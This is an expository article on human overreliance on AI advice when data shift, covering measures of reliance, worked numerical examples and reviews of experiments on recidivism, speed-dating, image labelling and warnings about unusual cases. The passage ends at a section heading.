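# Human overreliance on AI advice under distribution shift

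## What does it mean to rely too much on a model when the data change?

In many fields, a statistical model makes a prediction, and a person sees the prediction and makes the final decision. For example, a loan officer sees a predicted risk of default before granting or refusing a loan, and a doctor sees a suggested diagnosis before choosing a treatment. Organisations keep a person in this role largely because they expect that person to catch the model's mistakes. Overreliance means following the model's advice when the person would have done better without it.

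Relying too much on a model should be most dangerous on cases unlike its training data, where models are usually weakest. A sensible user would follow the model less on such cases. *You'd Better Stop!* (Chiang and Yin, 2021) and a study by Liu, Lai and Tan (2021) used experiments to examine whether people do so. To interpret their results, we need to be clear about what "unlike" means and what counts as relying on a model.

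### Why a model gets worse on unfamiliar cases

A distribution shift is a difference between the data that developers trained a model on and the data it receives in use. For example, network-security software trained on four-year-old traffic may face attacks that nobody had tried when its developers collected the data. In *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues (2009) call this dataset shift and define it as a change in the joint distribution of inputs and outputs.

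Suppose a model predicts an outcome y, such as a house's price, from an input x, such as its size. A distribution shift can change the mix of inputs, p(x), the relation between input and outcome, p(y|x), or both. A covariate shift changes p(x) but not p(y|x). Amos Storkey, in the opening chapter of that book, gives the example of predicting lung cancer from smoking habits. A public smoking ban changes how much people smoke, but a person with given habits runs the same risk as before. A housing boom is a distribution shift but not a covariate shift, because a house of the same size now sells for more.

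A case is in-distribution if it resembles the training data and out-of-distribution if it is of a kind that was rare or absent in that data. Some studies use the term "outlier" for an out-of-distribution case.

Covariate shift can harm a model that has not learned the true relation between its inputs and what it predicts, and real models seldom have. Storkey argues that a model with the true relation should keep working as long as that relation does not change. Storkey illustrates the problem with a straight line fitted to curved data, and the same problem can arise when a straight line is used to predict house prices from size.

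Suppose a house of s square metres costs 4s − 0.01s² thousand dollars (an invented formula), so each extra square metre adds a little less than the one before. The developers have sales records only for houses of 40 to 80 square metres, and they fit the straight line 32 + 2.8s. Within that range, the line is off by at most $4,000. For a house of 160 square metres, it predicts $480,000, but the true price is $384,000. The housing market hasn't changed, but the developers had no data on large houses, so their line doesn't reflect how the curve flattens.

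A more flexible model does not remove the problem. Had the developers fitted a curve of the right shape, noise in the recorded prices would still have left its bend slightly wrong, and an error in the bend grows with the square of the distance from the middle of the data. An error worth $800 at 80 square metres would be worth $20,000 at 160. (Covariate shift need not lower accuracy, since the new cases may happen to be easy ones. Experimenters have to measure the model on them to find out.)

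### How researchers measure reliance

The simplest measure of reliance is agreement, the share of cases in which the person's final answer matches the model's. It can be very misleading, because people can reach the same answer as the model without being influenced by it.

People can agree with a model less often after the data change even if they behave no differently. In an invented yes-or-no task, a person is right 70% of the time and a model 85% of the time, with independent errors. Both are right in 59.5% of cases and both wrong in 4.5%, so they agree in 64% of cases even if the person never sees the model's output. If the model's accuracy falls to 60% on out-of-distribution cases and the person's stays the same, agreement falls to 54%. A researcher who looked only at agreement might wrongly conclude that people had become more cautious.

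Reliance is the effect that seeing the advice has on the person's answer. To isolate it, most experimenters ask participants to answer first, then show the model's answer and let them revise. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of reliance and found this two-step design in 20 of them. It allows a measure that He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, call the switch fraction:

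switch fraction = (cases in which the person switched to the model's answer) ÷ (cases in which the two first disagreed)

In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) define a person's level of reliance in nearly the same way, as the probability that the person chooses the model's answer when it differs from their own. They point out that the level is undefined when the two answers are the same.

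The choice of measure can change a study's conclusion. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked people to guess from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000, then showed them a model's prediction. One comparison, with 27 participants, tested three ways of displaying the prediction. The display significantly affected how often people switched to the model's answer (p = .028), but on the same trials it had no detectable effect on how often their final answer agreed with the model's (p = .537). Agreement also counts trials on which the person and the model had already given the same answer, and those trials dilute the effect.

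Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2024), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, note two drawbacks of asking people for an answer before showing them the advice. Many real decisions include no such step, and people may cling to a guess once they have made it. An experimenter who shows the advice from the start needs a control group that doesn't see it. Reliance is then the difference between how often the two groups' answers match the advice.

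For numerical predictions the usual measure is the weight of advice, which Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, used in one of a series of experiments on apartment prices. With m for the model's prediction, u₁ for the person's first estimate and u₂ for the final one,

weight of advice = |u₂ − u₁| ÷ |m − u₁|

A weight of advice of 0 means that the person kept their initial estimate, and a weight of 1 means that they adopted the model's figure. Suppose the model's figure is $1.2 million and two people both finish at $1.1 million. The first started at $0.8 million and has a weight of advice of 0.75, while the second started at $1.1 million and has a weight of 0. Their final answers are equally close to the model's, but only the first person relied on it.

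### Following right advice and following wrong advice

A high switch fraction can be good or bad, depending on whether people switched to right or wrong answers. People can follow or override both right and wrong advice, and the totals for following and overriding don't separate the two kinds of advice.

Many studies count every acceptance of wrong advice as overreliance. This definition is broad, because it includes cases in which the person would have been wrong anyway. Schemmer and colleagues proposed two narrower measures in 2023, and ten of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review use them. Relative AI reliance measures how often people switch to the right answer when they were wrong at first and the model was right. Relative self-reliance measures how often people keep their answer when they were right at first and the model was wrong. Low relative self-reliance comes close to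 overreliance as defined above, because it means that people often gave up a right answer they already had.

Guo and colleagues object more fundamentally to scoring people case by case. Someone who is right 70% of the time and defers to a model that is right 85% of the time will sometimes follow it into an error, but may still have made the best choice given what they knew. Guo and colleagues therefore compare how often a person follows the model overall with how often an ideal decision-maker with the same information would, and call it overreliance when the person follows it more often. This seems the better approach to distribution shift, where the question is whether people follow the model too much across a whole class of cases.

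A control group without the model can show overreliance across a class of cases, or even on a single case. In their first apartment experiment, with 1,250 participants, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues included a one-bedroom apartment with two bathrooms. Their model added $350,000 for each bathroom and ignored the small number of bedrooms, so its prediction was far too high. Participants who saw the prediction partly corrected it. Their estimates were more accurate than the model's, but less accurate than those of participants who had no model. On ten ordinary apartments, participants with the model did better than those without it.

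### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. A person working alone is right in 70% of cases, familiar or not. A model is right in 85% of in-distribution cases and 60% of out-of-distribution cases. The person takes the model's answer 80% of the time in both and otherwise gives their own. If r is the rate of following, m the model's accuracy and h the person's, then

accuracy = r·m + (1 − r)·h

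| | In-distribution | Out-of-distribution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Person alone | 70% | 70% |
| Model alone | 85% | 60% |
| Person following the model 80% of the time | 82% | 62% |

The same habit of following the model's advice raises the person's accuracy by 12 percentage points on familiar (in-distribution) cases but lowers it by 8 on unfamiliar (out-of-distribution) ones, where the person would do better to ignore the model. If the model's errors are independent of the person's, the model is right and the person wrong in 25.5% of familiar cases, and the reverse holds in 10.5%. On unfamiliar cases the figures are 18% and 28%, so following the model introduces more errors than it corrects.

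A person who looks only at their average result might not notice for a long time that the model is making them worse on every unfamiliar kind of case. Their average can still be better with the model than without it, because overall accuracy stays above 70% until three in five cases are out-of-distribution.

The formula assumes that following does not depend on whether the advice is right. Under that assumption the result is a weighted average of m and h and can never exceed the larger of them. It therefore rules out complementary performance, in which a person and a model together are more accurate than either alone. (Schoeffer and colleagues ask only that the final decisions be better than the model's. The 62% would pass that test, although the person loses by taking part in the arrangement.)

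Dropping the assumption changes the result a good deal. Suppose that on out-of-distribution cases the person follows all of the right advice and half of the wrong advice. The person still follows 80% of the advice, since 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, but accuracy is now 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.7, or 74%, which is better than either the person or the model alone. Guo and colleagues similarly distinguish reliance loss, which comes from following the model too often or too seldom overall, from discrimination loss, which comes from following it on the wrong occasions. A remedy that makes people follow the model less everywhere can reduce reliance loss on out-of-distribution cases, but it would lower accuracy on familiar ones.

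### Why a stated test accuracy does not settle the matter

A user deciding how far to follow a model often has only one number to go on, its accuracy on held-out data, which are examples the developers set aside before training. These usually come from the same source as the training examples. In the house-price example, they would all be small houses, and the line would predict their prices very well. The 85% in the worked example is this kind of number, and it gives no indication of the 60%. *Debugging as an Intervention to Facilitate Appropriate Reliance on AI Systems* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024) describes performance feedback tied to one dataset as unreliable because models perform so differently on out-of-distribution data.

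A model's stated accuracy can affect how much people rely on it, even when its accuracy on the cases they see is different. In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Vaughan and Wallach (2019) asked 1,994 people to predict whether speed daters would want to see their dates again. The researchers told some participants nothing about the model's accuracy and told others that it was 60%, 70%, 90% or 95%. These figures were all true, because the researchers had built four models with those accuracies on held-out data. They then picked forty cases on which all four models made identical predictions, 80% of them correct. The stated accuracy still affected how often participants changed their answers to match the model's.

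Even a worthless accuracy figure can make people follow a model more. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, a study of how people detect deceptive text, Lai and Tan (2018) found that participants followed a model more when told its accuracy was 50% than when told nothing about its accuracy. The effect almost vanished when the researchers also explained the percentage as a frequency.

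Seeing how a model performs can correct a misleading accuracy figure. Yin and colleagues showed participants halfway through how often the model had been right so far, and its stated accuracy then influenced them less. In a further experiment, where the model had been right only 55% of the time, the stated accuracy had almost no effect. Those participants got this feedback after twenty cases, but a loan officer may wait years to learn whether a borrower repaid, and even then may have seen too few unfamiliar applicants to notice a pattern.

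## Do people notice that a model is less reliable on unfamiliar cases?

In the experiment closest to this question, Chiang and Yin's study of reliance under covariate shift, people relied on the model more for out-of-distribution cases, where it performed worse. This summary of the result comes from *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022), a study of content moderation. The task seems to have been predicting house prices, since *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) cites the experiment as an example of crowdsourced research on that task.

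Findings differ across studies. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021) got contrasting results in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* when people predicted whether defendants would reoffend. *Warnings and Endorsements* describes a milder failing, in which people adjust a model's predictions by amounts that are too similar for ordinary and unusual cases.

### When it is reasonable to rely more on a worse model

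Relying more on a model where it is worse sounds like a plain mistake, but it need not be one, because unfamiliar cases are often harder for people too. Suppose a person and a model both estimate a price, with typical (root-mean-square) errors of u and v. If their errors are unrelated, the most accurate blend of the two estimates gives the model a weight of

best weight on the model = u² ÷ (u² + v²)

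In an invented example, the person is typically off by $30,000 on familiar houses and the model by $20,000, so the best weight on the model is 0.69. On unfamiliar houses, the model's typical error doubles to $40,000. If the person's error stays at $30,000, the best weight falls to 0.36. But if the person's error triples to $90,000, the best weight rises to 0.84, so the person should rely on the model more even though its error has doubled.

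Chiang and Yin's result therefore shows overreliance only if people would have done better on the unfamiliar cases by following the model less, which depends on how well they do on those cases without it. The result does suggest that a drop in the model's accuracy is not enough by itself to make people rely on it less.

Even a statistician with past data on both forecasters may struggle to say how the weights on human and AI forecasts should change when the topic is new. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) tested formulas that combine the two with fixed weights. The researchers fitted each formula on all topics but one, then tested it on the one left out. On some topics, accuracy fell little or not at all. On questions about prices, a formula fitted on other topics was more accurate than one fitted on the price questions themselves, perhaps because it was fitted on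 more data. The study did not test how people use advice, but its results are evidence against the view that users should always discount AI advice by a standard amount when the topic is new.

### When the errors are easy to see

People can notice a bad model when its mistakes are easy to see. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* describes a model trained to detect toxic comments on Wikipedia. When the model was applied to Reddit comments, its F1 score, a measure that penalises both false alarms and missed cases, fell from about 0.8 to about 0.6. The paper also mentions, as an anecdote, that the researchers deployed a version of the model on one Reddit forum to report comments it predicted to be toxic. The moderators asked them to shut it down because it raised too many false alarms.

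Unlike a loan officer, those moderators could read and judge each false alarm in a few seconds, because it came with the flagged comment. One of the Reddit comments that the model wrongly flagged came from a Pakistani gamer complaining about a ban. Toxic comments that the model missed would have generated no report, so the moderators could have overlooked these errors. This single incident also doesn't show how they would have treated a model trained on their own forum.

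When users learn the right answer late or never, as often happens with loans, they have to judge the model by something other than its past accuracy.

### Judging a model by how often it agrees

In *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, Lu and Yin (2021) tested whether people who get little feedback on a model's performance judge it by how often it agrees with them on cases where they feel sure. The idea came from research showing that people tend to treat their own view as objective and discount human advisers who disagree with it.

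The task was again speed dating, and participants answered before and after seeing a model's prediction. In a pilot study, 315 people had each worked through 20 cases from a pool of 214 and rated their confidence. From these, Lu and Yin identified 54 cases on which people felt very confident. On some of these cases, most people were wrong.

In the first experiment, every participant saw the same thirty cases. The first twenty came from the high-confidence set, and on each of them at least 80% of the pilot participants had given the same answer. This let Lu and Yin control how often a model would agree with a typical participant. They built three models, which gave the majority's answer on 40%, 70% or 100% of the twenty cases, and assigned each participant to one. Participants never learned how often the model was right. Lu and Yin used the last ten cases to measure reliance, and found that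 participants followed the model more if it had agreed with them more often on the first twenty.

A second experiment repeated this but told participants, between the two phases, how accurate the model had been on the first twenty cases (either 50% or 80%). Their reliance then depended mostly on that figure, and their earlier agreement with the model no longer made much difference.

The third experiment varied how confident people were in the cases where they agreed with the model and, separately, in the cases where they disagreed. People relied on the model less after confidently disagreeing with it if they had also felt confident in most of the cases where they agreed. Confident disagreement had no effect if they had felt unsure about most of those cases.

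None of the three experiments involved a distribution shift. All the cases came from one set of speed-dating events, and Lu and Yin varied the models' answers, what participants knew about accuracy, and how sure participants felt. The experiments therefore support the claim that people judge a model by how often it agrees with them when they have little else to go on. We have to infer that this habit keeps people from noticing a drop in accuracy on unfamiliar cases, but I think a little arithmetic can make that inference a strong one.

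A person can judge a model by how often it agrees with them only to the extent that their own answers are good. If someone is right on 90% of the familiar cases they feel sure about, and the model's errors are unrelated to theirs, the two will agree on 78% of those cases when the model is 85% accurate and on 58% when it is 60% accurate. It would take about 25 cases to distinguish that difference from chance. On unfamiliar cases, the same person might be right only 60% of the time. They would then agree with the 85% accurate model on 57% of cases and with the 60% accurate model on 52%, and it would take about 400 cases to tell the two models apart.

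Agreement can also be high because the person and the model make the same mistake. In the house-price example from the previous section, an 80-square-metre house costs $256,000, or $3,200 per square metre. A buyer who knows only such houses might apply that rate to a 160-square-metre house and estimate $512,000. The model's estimate of $480,000 would then seem reasonable, even a little cautious, although the true price is $384,000. Both have extended a pattern from small houses to a large one, and the buyer takes the model's similar figure as confirmation. Lu and Yin warn more generally that people unaware of their own biases may rely too much on a model that shares them and too little on a model that could correct them.

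In their third experiment, confident disagreement with the model did not reduce people's reliance on it when much of their agreement came on cases they felt unsure about. The same could happen under a shift if people feel unsure about most unfamiliar cases. A user might then spot a clear error and still follow the model as before. Nobody seems to have tested this under a shift.

### Why an overall score may not reveal the problem

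Feedback on accuracy should help, as it did in Yin and colleagues' experiments. In one, the model got only 55% of the early cases right, which resembles what a user would see after a severe shift. But the researchers produced the low score by choosing which speed-dating cases to show, without introducing a new kind of case. Participants learned that the model was worse overall than advertised, but they had no chance to learn that its accuracy could differ between kinds of cases.

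A single accuracy score can easily hide such a difference. Suppose that four of a user's first twenty cases are out-of-distribution, and that the model is right on 85% of the familiar cases and 60% of the others. On average it will get sixteen of the twenty right, or 80%. A user who expected 85% would see only one more error than expected and have no reason to worry. Lu and Yin's second experiment suggests that the score could even do some harm, because people who had one paid little attention to their own disagreements with the model. Those disagreements might have been the only sign that the model was less reliable on the four unfamiliar cases.

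### Cases that people know to be outside the training data

Users can know that a model is bad at a task without knowing whether a case lies outside its training data, and vice versa. Participants who learned that Lu and Yin's model was right half the time on a yes-or-no question knew that it did badly, but knew nothing about its training data. In an unannounced shift, users know neither. The buyer of the large house sees an ordinary house and an ordinary-looking prediction, and doesn't know that the developers' records included no houses over 80 square metres.

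Experiments that vary the distribution itself are still scarce. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* called them rare in 2022, and there seem to be none from 2025 or 2026 that compare people's reliance on a language model or a clinical AI system between cases inside and outside its training distribution. In the nearest recent study, *Investigating the Effects of Classification Model Error Type on Trust-relevant Criteria* (2025), Harris, Capiola and colleagues had 130 people supervise a model with a much simpler task, labelling pictures as cats or dogs.

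In each of five rounds, participants saw fifteen pictures labelled by a model and had eighteen seconds to correct any wrong labels. A green border meant the model was at least 80% confident in its label, and a yellow border meant it was less confident. The model got five pictures wrong in every round, all with yellow borders. One group's five were cats and dogs, while the other's were squirrels and other small mammals, which the model had no category for. The instructions said that the model could classify only cats and dogs, and participants could choose "other" as a correction. Each picture left with a wrong label cost them 25 cents of a $5 bonus.

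Harris and colleagues expected the group with the other animals to do better, since a squirrel labelled "cat" is clearly an error and its cause is easy to see. That group responded faster, and its members rated their understanding of how the model worked higher (p = .039), but they corrected fewer of the errors. The two groups' stated willingness to rely on the model did not differ significantly.

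The lower number of corrections is the most interesting result, because these participants knew what the model could not do and saw a warning on every error. Some may have left the label unchanged because they felt that a squirrel was outside the model's job, but this is a guess. Both groups still corrected many of the model's errors. The average bonus was $3.30, which implies that participants finished with about seven wrong labels out of 75, compared with 25 for the model alone.

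The finding on willingness to rely is harder to interpret because participants answered those questions at the end, about the model as a whole, after seeing their own results. Someone who trusted the model on cats and dogs and ignored it on squirrels could have given the same answers as someone who trusted it equally on everything. The model also made the same number of errors in both groups, so the experiment compared two kinds of error and did not test whether people notice a fall in accuracy. And because every error came with a yellow border, we cannot tell whether people would have noticed the unfamiliar cases without it.

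## Does the answer depend on the task, and do interactive explanations help?

Liu and colleagues varied the distribution in three datasets, so their experiment can show whether people's behaviour depends on the task. ICPSR holds US Department of Justice records on 40,551 defendants, and participants predicted whether a defendant released before trial would miss a court date or be arrested again. COMPAS covers 7,214 defendants, and participants predicted whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. BIOS contains short online biographies, and participants guessed which of five professions each person had.

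To create a shift, the researchers trained each model on only part of the data. The ICPSR model learned from defendants aged 25 or over and the COMPAS model from those aged 26 or over, so younger defendants were out-of-distribution. The BIOS model learned from biographies of at least 281 characters, so shorter ones were out-of-distribution. Dividing cases by an input such as age produces a covariate shift or something close to it, though the researchers also balanced the outcomes among the test cases, which somewhat changes the relation between input and outcome. All three models were linear, meaning they add up a weight for each feature, such as a prior arrest or a particular word.

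For each dataset, 1,296 crowdworkers practised on a few examples and then judged ten in-distribution and ten out-of-distribution cases. They were split into six groups of 216. One group had no help at any stage. Two groups saw the model's predictions with static or interactive explanations during practice, but judged the test cases without help. The other three groups also saw predictions with static or interactive explanations on the test cases.

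The accuracies of people with no help and of the models were as follows.

| | Person, in-distribution | Model, in-distribution | Person, out-of-distribution | Model, out-of-distribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ICPSR | 60.9% | 68.4% | 55.9% | 55.0% |
| COMPAS | 60.0% | 65.5% | 54.5% | 56.1% |
| BIOS | 63.5% | 84.1% | 68.4% | 76.6% |

### Accuracy and agreement

On in-distribution cases, every group was less accurate than the model in all three datasets. The gap narrowed on out-of-distribution cases in nearly every group, but no group beat the model by a statistically significant margin. In BIOS, every group was still significantly less accurate than the model.

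The narrower gap is weak evidence that people and models worked well together. In ICPSR, people with no help were 7.5 points less accurate than the model on older defendants and 0.9 points more accurate on younger ones. The difference shifted by 8.4 points without any collaboration because the model's accuracy dropped much further than theirs.

Agreement moved in different directions depending on the task. In ICPSR, it was about ten points lower for younger defendants, and the difference was significant in all six groups. In COMPAS, agreement was significantly lower in four of the six. In BIOS, it tended to be slightly higher on the short biographies, but the difference was always under four points and was significant in only one group.

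Liu and colleagues suggest that people in the recidivism tasks seemed to recognise that the model was more likely to be wrong about younger defendants. They think people are more confident about guessing professions, but that a short text may leave them too unsure to decide, so they turn to the model. A pilot offers some support, as its 15 volunteers felt more confident about professions than about defendants. However, crowdworkers with no help did better on short biographies than on long ones. For the explanation to hold, people would have to feel less sure about short biographies while being right about them more often. That is possible, but the researchers report no case-by-case confidence ratings that could settle it.

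Higher agreement on short biographies was justified, whatever its cause, because the model was still 8 points more accurate than people working alone. Copying all its answers would have beaten the average of every group. This suggests that participants followed the BIOS model too little even where it was weakest.

### How much of the change is reliance?

In ICPSR, agreement with the model's predictions also fell among people who never saw a prediction. They had no advice to grow wary of, so reduced reliance can't explain the whole fall. Liu and colleagues partly allow for this by treating agreement as a sign of trust only in the groups that saw predictions on the test cases. But they call agreement with wrong predictions "overtrust" in every group, including the one that worked alone.

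Lower accuracy explains some of the fall in agreement. If the errors of people working alone were independent of the model's, the accuracies in the table would give 54% agreement on older ICPSR defendants and 51% on younger ones. That is a fall of about three points, and the observed fall was about ten.

The rest probably comes from people and the model using the same clues. If their errors were unrelated, people working alone would agree with 61% of the model's right predictions about older defendants and 39% of its wrong ones. In the experiment, people agreed with the wrong predictions about as often as with the right ones, or slightly more often. In a yes-or-no task with these accuracies, people can agree equally often with right and wrong predictions only if they agree with about 80% of all predictions. A person and a linear model will both tend to rate a defendant as risky if the defendant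 has a long record of arrests or a missed court date, and both will be wrong when such a defendant keeps to the terms. Younger defendants have had less time to build up a record, so there may be fewer shared clues and the two judgements may differ more often.

The same arithmetic may explain why people agreed with right predictions more often than with wrong ones for younger ICPSR defendants. Liu and colleagues take this difference to mean that people detect the model's mistakes more accurately out-of-distribution. Suppose that overall agreement is 70% on these defendants, ten points below the 80% above. If people are 55.9% accurate and the model is 55.0% accurate, people must agree with about 74% of its right predictions and 66% of its wrong ones, even if they never see the predictions. The difference was significant in three groups, two of which worked on the test cases without predictions.

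Comparing the groups that saw predictions with those that didn't gives a better measure of reliance, because the researchers assigned people to groups at random. Seeing predictions made people agree with more of the wrong ones. On short biographies, all three groups that saw predictions agreed with wrong ones more often than any of the three groups that didn't. In ICPSR, all three groups with predictions agreed with more wrong predictions about younger defendants than the group with no help did, and in COMPAS two of the three did. So people relied on the models out-of-distribution, and made some errors they would otherwise have avoided.

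Those errors did not make people less accurate overall. On short biographies, people shown predictions were generally more accurate than people who weren't. In ICPSR, accuracy did not differ significantly between any of the groups, and too much or too little reliance alone could hardly have made it differ. Someone who always followed the model on younger defendants would be right 55.0% of the time, and someone who always ignored it 55.9%. Guo and colleagues use an extreme version of this situation, in which neither the person nor the model has any information about the answer, to argue that researchers should measure misplaced reliance by how much it reduces performance. By that measure, the ICPSR task was poorly suited to studying overreliance, because overreliance could lower accuracy by less than one percentage point.

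These results don't show whether the predictions influenced people less on out-of-distribution cases than on in-distribution ones, because Liu and colleagues do not compare how much seeing predictions raised agreement on each kind of case. In the COMPAS task, all three groups without predictions agreed with the model significantly less on younger defendants, while two of the three groups with predictions did not. This may mean that seeing predictions raised agreement more on younger defendants, so that reliance was higher there, the same direction Chiang and Yin found in their own task. The evidence is weak, though, because the third group with predictions did show a significant fall, and finding a significant result in one group but not in another doesn't establish that the groups differ.

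Asking participants for an answer before showing them the prediction would have allowed a more direct measure of reliance, such as the switch fraction. Raees and Papangelis set a stricter standard and excluded from their review any study that measured reliance only by accuracy, agreement or switching. Nobody seems to have reanalysed Liu and colleagues' data to separate reliance from coincidental agreement, or to have directly replicated their experiment.

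### How the researchers chose the shift

Liu and colleagues chose their data splits and samples to produce a clear drop in the models' accuracy. They tried splitting the data by gender but dropped this because accuracy differed by only 1 point in ICPSR and 3 in BIOS. They tried three ways of dividing the ICPSR defendants by age and kept the one with the largest accuracy gap. For the experiment, they drew five random samples, each with 180 in-distribution and 180 out-of-distribution cases, and again kept the one with the largest gap.

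The choice of seed matters because, with 180 cases of each kind, chance alone typically moves the measured gap by about five points. Picking the largest gap from five independent samples would overstate the true gap by about six points on average. The researchers acknowledge that their in-distribution sample for ICPSR was easier for the model than the full test set.

The model was worse on the out-of-distribution cases that participants saw, so this selection does not invalidate comparisons of how people behaved on them. But it favoured in-distribution cases that happened to suit the model and out-of-distribution cases that happened not to, which would have changed the model's accuracy more than people's. Some of the narrowing of the gap between people and models therefore comes from the sampling. The discarded gender splits also suggest that many real shifts would reduce the model's accuracy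 less.

The results may not apply elsewhere for other reasons. The participants were crowdworkers who typically spent nine or ten minutes on the whole task, and on younger defendants they did only slightly better than chance. Judges may know things about young defendants that the participants did not. Each dataset had a single dividing line between familiar and unfamiliar cases, whereas in practice the change is gradual. The linear models were also far simpler than the systems many people now consult, and it is unclear in which direction this would change the results.

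### Interactive explanations

The researchers hoped that people would spot bad predictions more easily if they could question the model. The static explanations marked in colour the features that pushed the prediction one way or the other. The interactive version added a what-if tool that let participants change a defendant's age with a slider, or pick another race or offence from a menu, and see whether the prediction changed. In BIOS, participants could delete words from the biography. The tool also listed the weight of every feature.

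Interactive explanations did not significantly improve accuracy over static ones in any of the datasets, for either in-distribution or out-of-distribution cases. They also did not reduce how often people agreed with wrong predictions. In ICPSR, the group that had interactive explanations throughout agreed with more wrong predictions than any other group, though not significantly more than the group that had static explanations throughout. Yet in both recidivism tasks, people with interactive explanations were more likely to call the model's help useful, so an organisation that relied on user feedback would probably have kept them.

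The pilot gives some idea of what went wrong. Volunteers either ignored the tool or played with it for a long time. One of them said, "I know how it works, but I don't know what I should do." Before the main experiment, the researchers added a video and a reminder to use the tool.

A deeper problem is that a what-if tool shows how a prediction depends on the inputs but not where the training data ended. In the house-price example, each extra square metre would add the same $2,800 whether the user moved the slider from 60 to 70 or from 150 to 160, which is far beyond the developers' records. Similarly, a participant could change a defendant's age from 40 to 20 and get an equally definite answer, although the model had not been trained on any 20-year-olds.

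The tool may also have drawn attention to the wrong features. At the end of the recidivism tasks, participants named the three features that influenced them most. Those who used the interactive version named age and type of offence more often in ICPSR, and race and sex more often in COMPAS. In ICPSR they were less likely to name prior convictions, one of the three features most closely related to the outcome. Liu and colleagues worry that interactive explanations reinforce people's existing biases. They call this evidence preliminary, and it relies on participants' own accounts of their reasoning. In COMPAS, race was also among the three features most closely related to the outcome, so paying attention to it did not necessarily make predictions worse.

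*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) later measured the effect of such explainable AI (XAI) tools on reliance more directly, although without a distribution shift. In the experiment, 306 people judged ten loan applications each, first alone and then with a prediction from a model that was right 70% of the time. Some participants saw only the prediction, while others also had a dashboard with five kinds of explanation, including a what-if tool. Because both groups saw the prediction, comparing them separates the effect of explanations from the effect of the advice itself, which Liu and colleagues could not do.

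With the dashboard, agreement rose from 74% to 86%, and the switch fraction rose from 31% to 57%. Accuracy rose from 62% to 65%, which was not a significant gain. Much of the extra reliance was misplaced. When participants had been right at first and the model was wrong, they kept their own answer 57% of the time without the dashboard and 29% of the time with it. With a chat assistant that used GPT-4 to explain the predictions, they did so only 11% of the time. He and colleagues suggest that the explanations gave people an illusion of understanding the model. The dashboard combined five tools, so the separate effect of the what-if tool is unknown.

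People did outperform a weak model in a preliminary experiment reported in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues, 2026). The 42 participants forecast bike rentals with help from a model that the researchers had deliberately trained on too little data. Their forecasts were off by 99 rentals on average, compared with 121 for the model. A chat assistant that answered questions about the model helped them no more than a fixed page of written answers.

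The explanations may not have caused this improvement, because every participant had charts of how each feature affected the forecast and there was no group without them for comparison. Kruschel and colleagues also told participants that the model was imperfect and showed them the true figures in sixteen practice rounds, half of which the researchers had chosen because the model did badly on them. The study also did not test a distribution shift in the usual sense, since the researchers removed training data at random rather than removing a particular kind of case.

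The task may have mattered too. The bike model predicted more rentals in high winds, which anyone who has cycled would find odd. In the recidivism pilot, a volunteer also objected when the ICPSR model linked violent offences with keeping to the terms of release. But the model had learned that link from real records, and Liu and colleagues think it may reflect defendants being more careful when they face serious consequences. An explanation that exposes a strange pattern helps only if the person can tell whether the pattern is wrong or just unexpected.

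## What helps people to rely less where the model is weak?

What-if tools and dashboards leave people to work out which cases are unfamiliar. A more direct remedy is to tell them. *Warnings and Endorsements*, by Matthew DiSorbo and three co-authors, tested this in a set of experiments. A journal had accepted the paper by July 2025.

### Warning people about unusual cases

The researchers treat the person's job as correcting a model's bias, meaning the amount by which its predictions tend to be too high or too low on a given kind of case. If m is the model's prediction and a is the person's adjustment, the final estimate is m + a. With a* for the best adjustment,

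distance from the optimal prediction = |(m + a) − (m + a*)| = |a − a*|

The best adjustment to a prediction should be larger for out-of-distribution cases. In the house-price example, the straight line is at most $4,000 too low for houses of 40 to 80 square metres, but $96,000 too high for a house of 160 square metres. A buyer who takes $30,000 off every prediction makes the estimates for small houses much worse and removes less than a third of the error on the large one. The researchers expected people to behave somewhat like this buyer, with too little difference between their adjustments for ordinary and unusual cases.

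In the first experiment, participants who saw a mix of ordinary and unusual (out-of-distribution) cases ended up 143% to 176% further from the optimal prediction than those who saw only one kind. Since people who saw only unusual cases did much better, the main difficulty was knowing when to change the correction, rather than correcting the model on unusual cases. An experiment that shows people only unusual cases could therefore underestimate the problem, because most users meet a mixture.

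The second experiment added warnings that a case's feature values were unusual for the model and endorsements that they were ordinary. Warnings reduced the distance from the optimal prediction by 35% on average, endorsements by 28%, and both together by 49%. If these participants would otherwise have been as far off as those in the first experiment, then even with both messages they would still have been 24% to 41% further from the optimal prediction than people who saw only one kind of case.

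It is a little surprising that combining the messages helps. Someone who knows that every unusual case gets a warning can infer that a case without one is ordinary, so an endorsement adds no information. People probably notice a message more readily than its absence.

People scored worse in these experiments if they adjusted too much or too little. If warnings had made people distrust the model everywhere, their estimates on ordinary cases would have become worse and offset some of the gain. The averages don't rule out some harm of this kind, but the overall effect was clearly positive.

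A third experiment included what the researchers call "fringeliers", cases with features just outside the range of the training data. These could be a problem for a warning that is either on or off. For a house of 82 square metres, the straight line is only $840 too high, less than its largest error on familiar houses. A buyer who responded to the warning by making the correction suited to a house of 160 square metres would end up with a much larger error. Warnings and endorsements remained effective when such cases were included.

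Such warnings require a system that can recognise unusual cases. Checking whether each feature lies within its training range is easy, but it misses unusual combinations, such as a 45-square-metre house with four bathrooms when the only four-bathroom houses in the training data were much larger. It also helps little with photographs or sound recordings, which have no short list of features to check.

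### When a detector issues the warning

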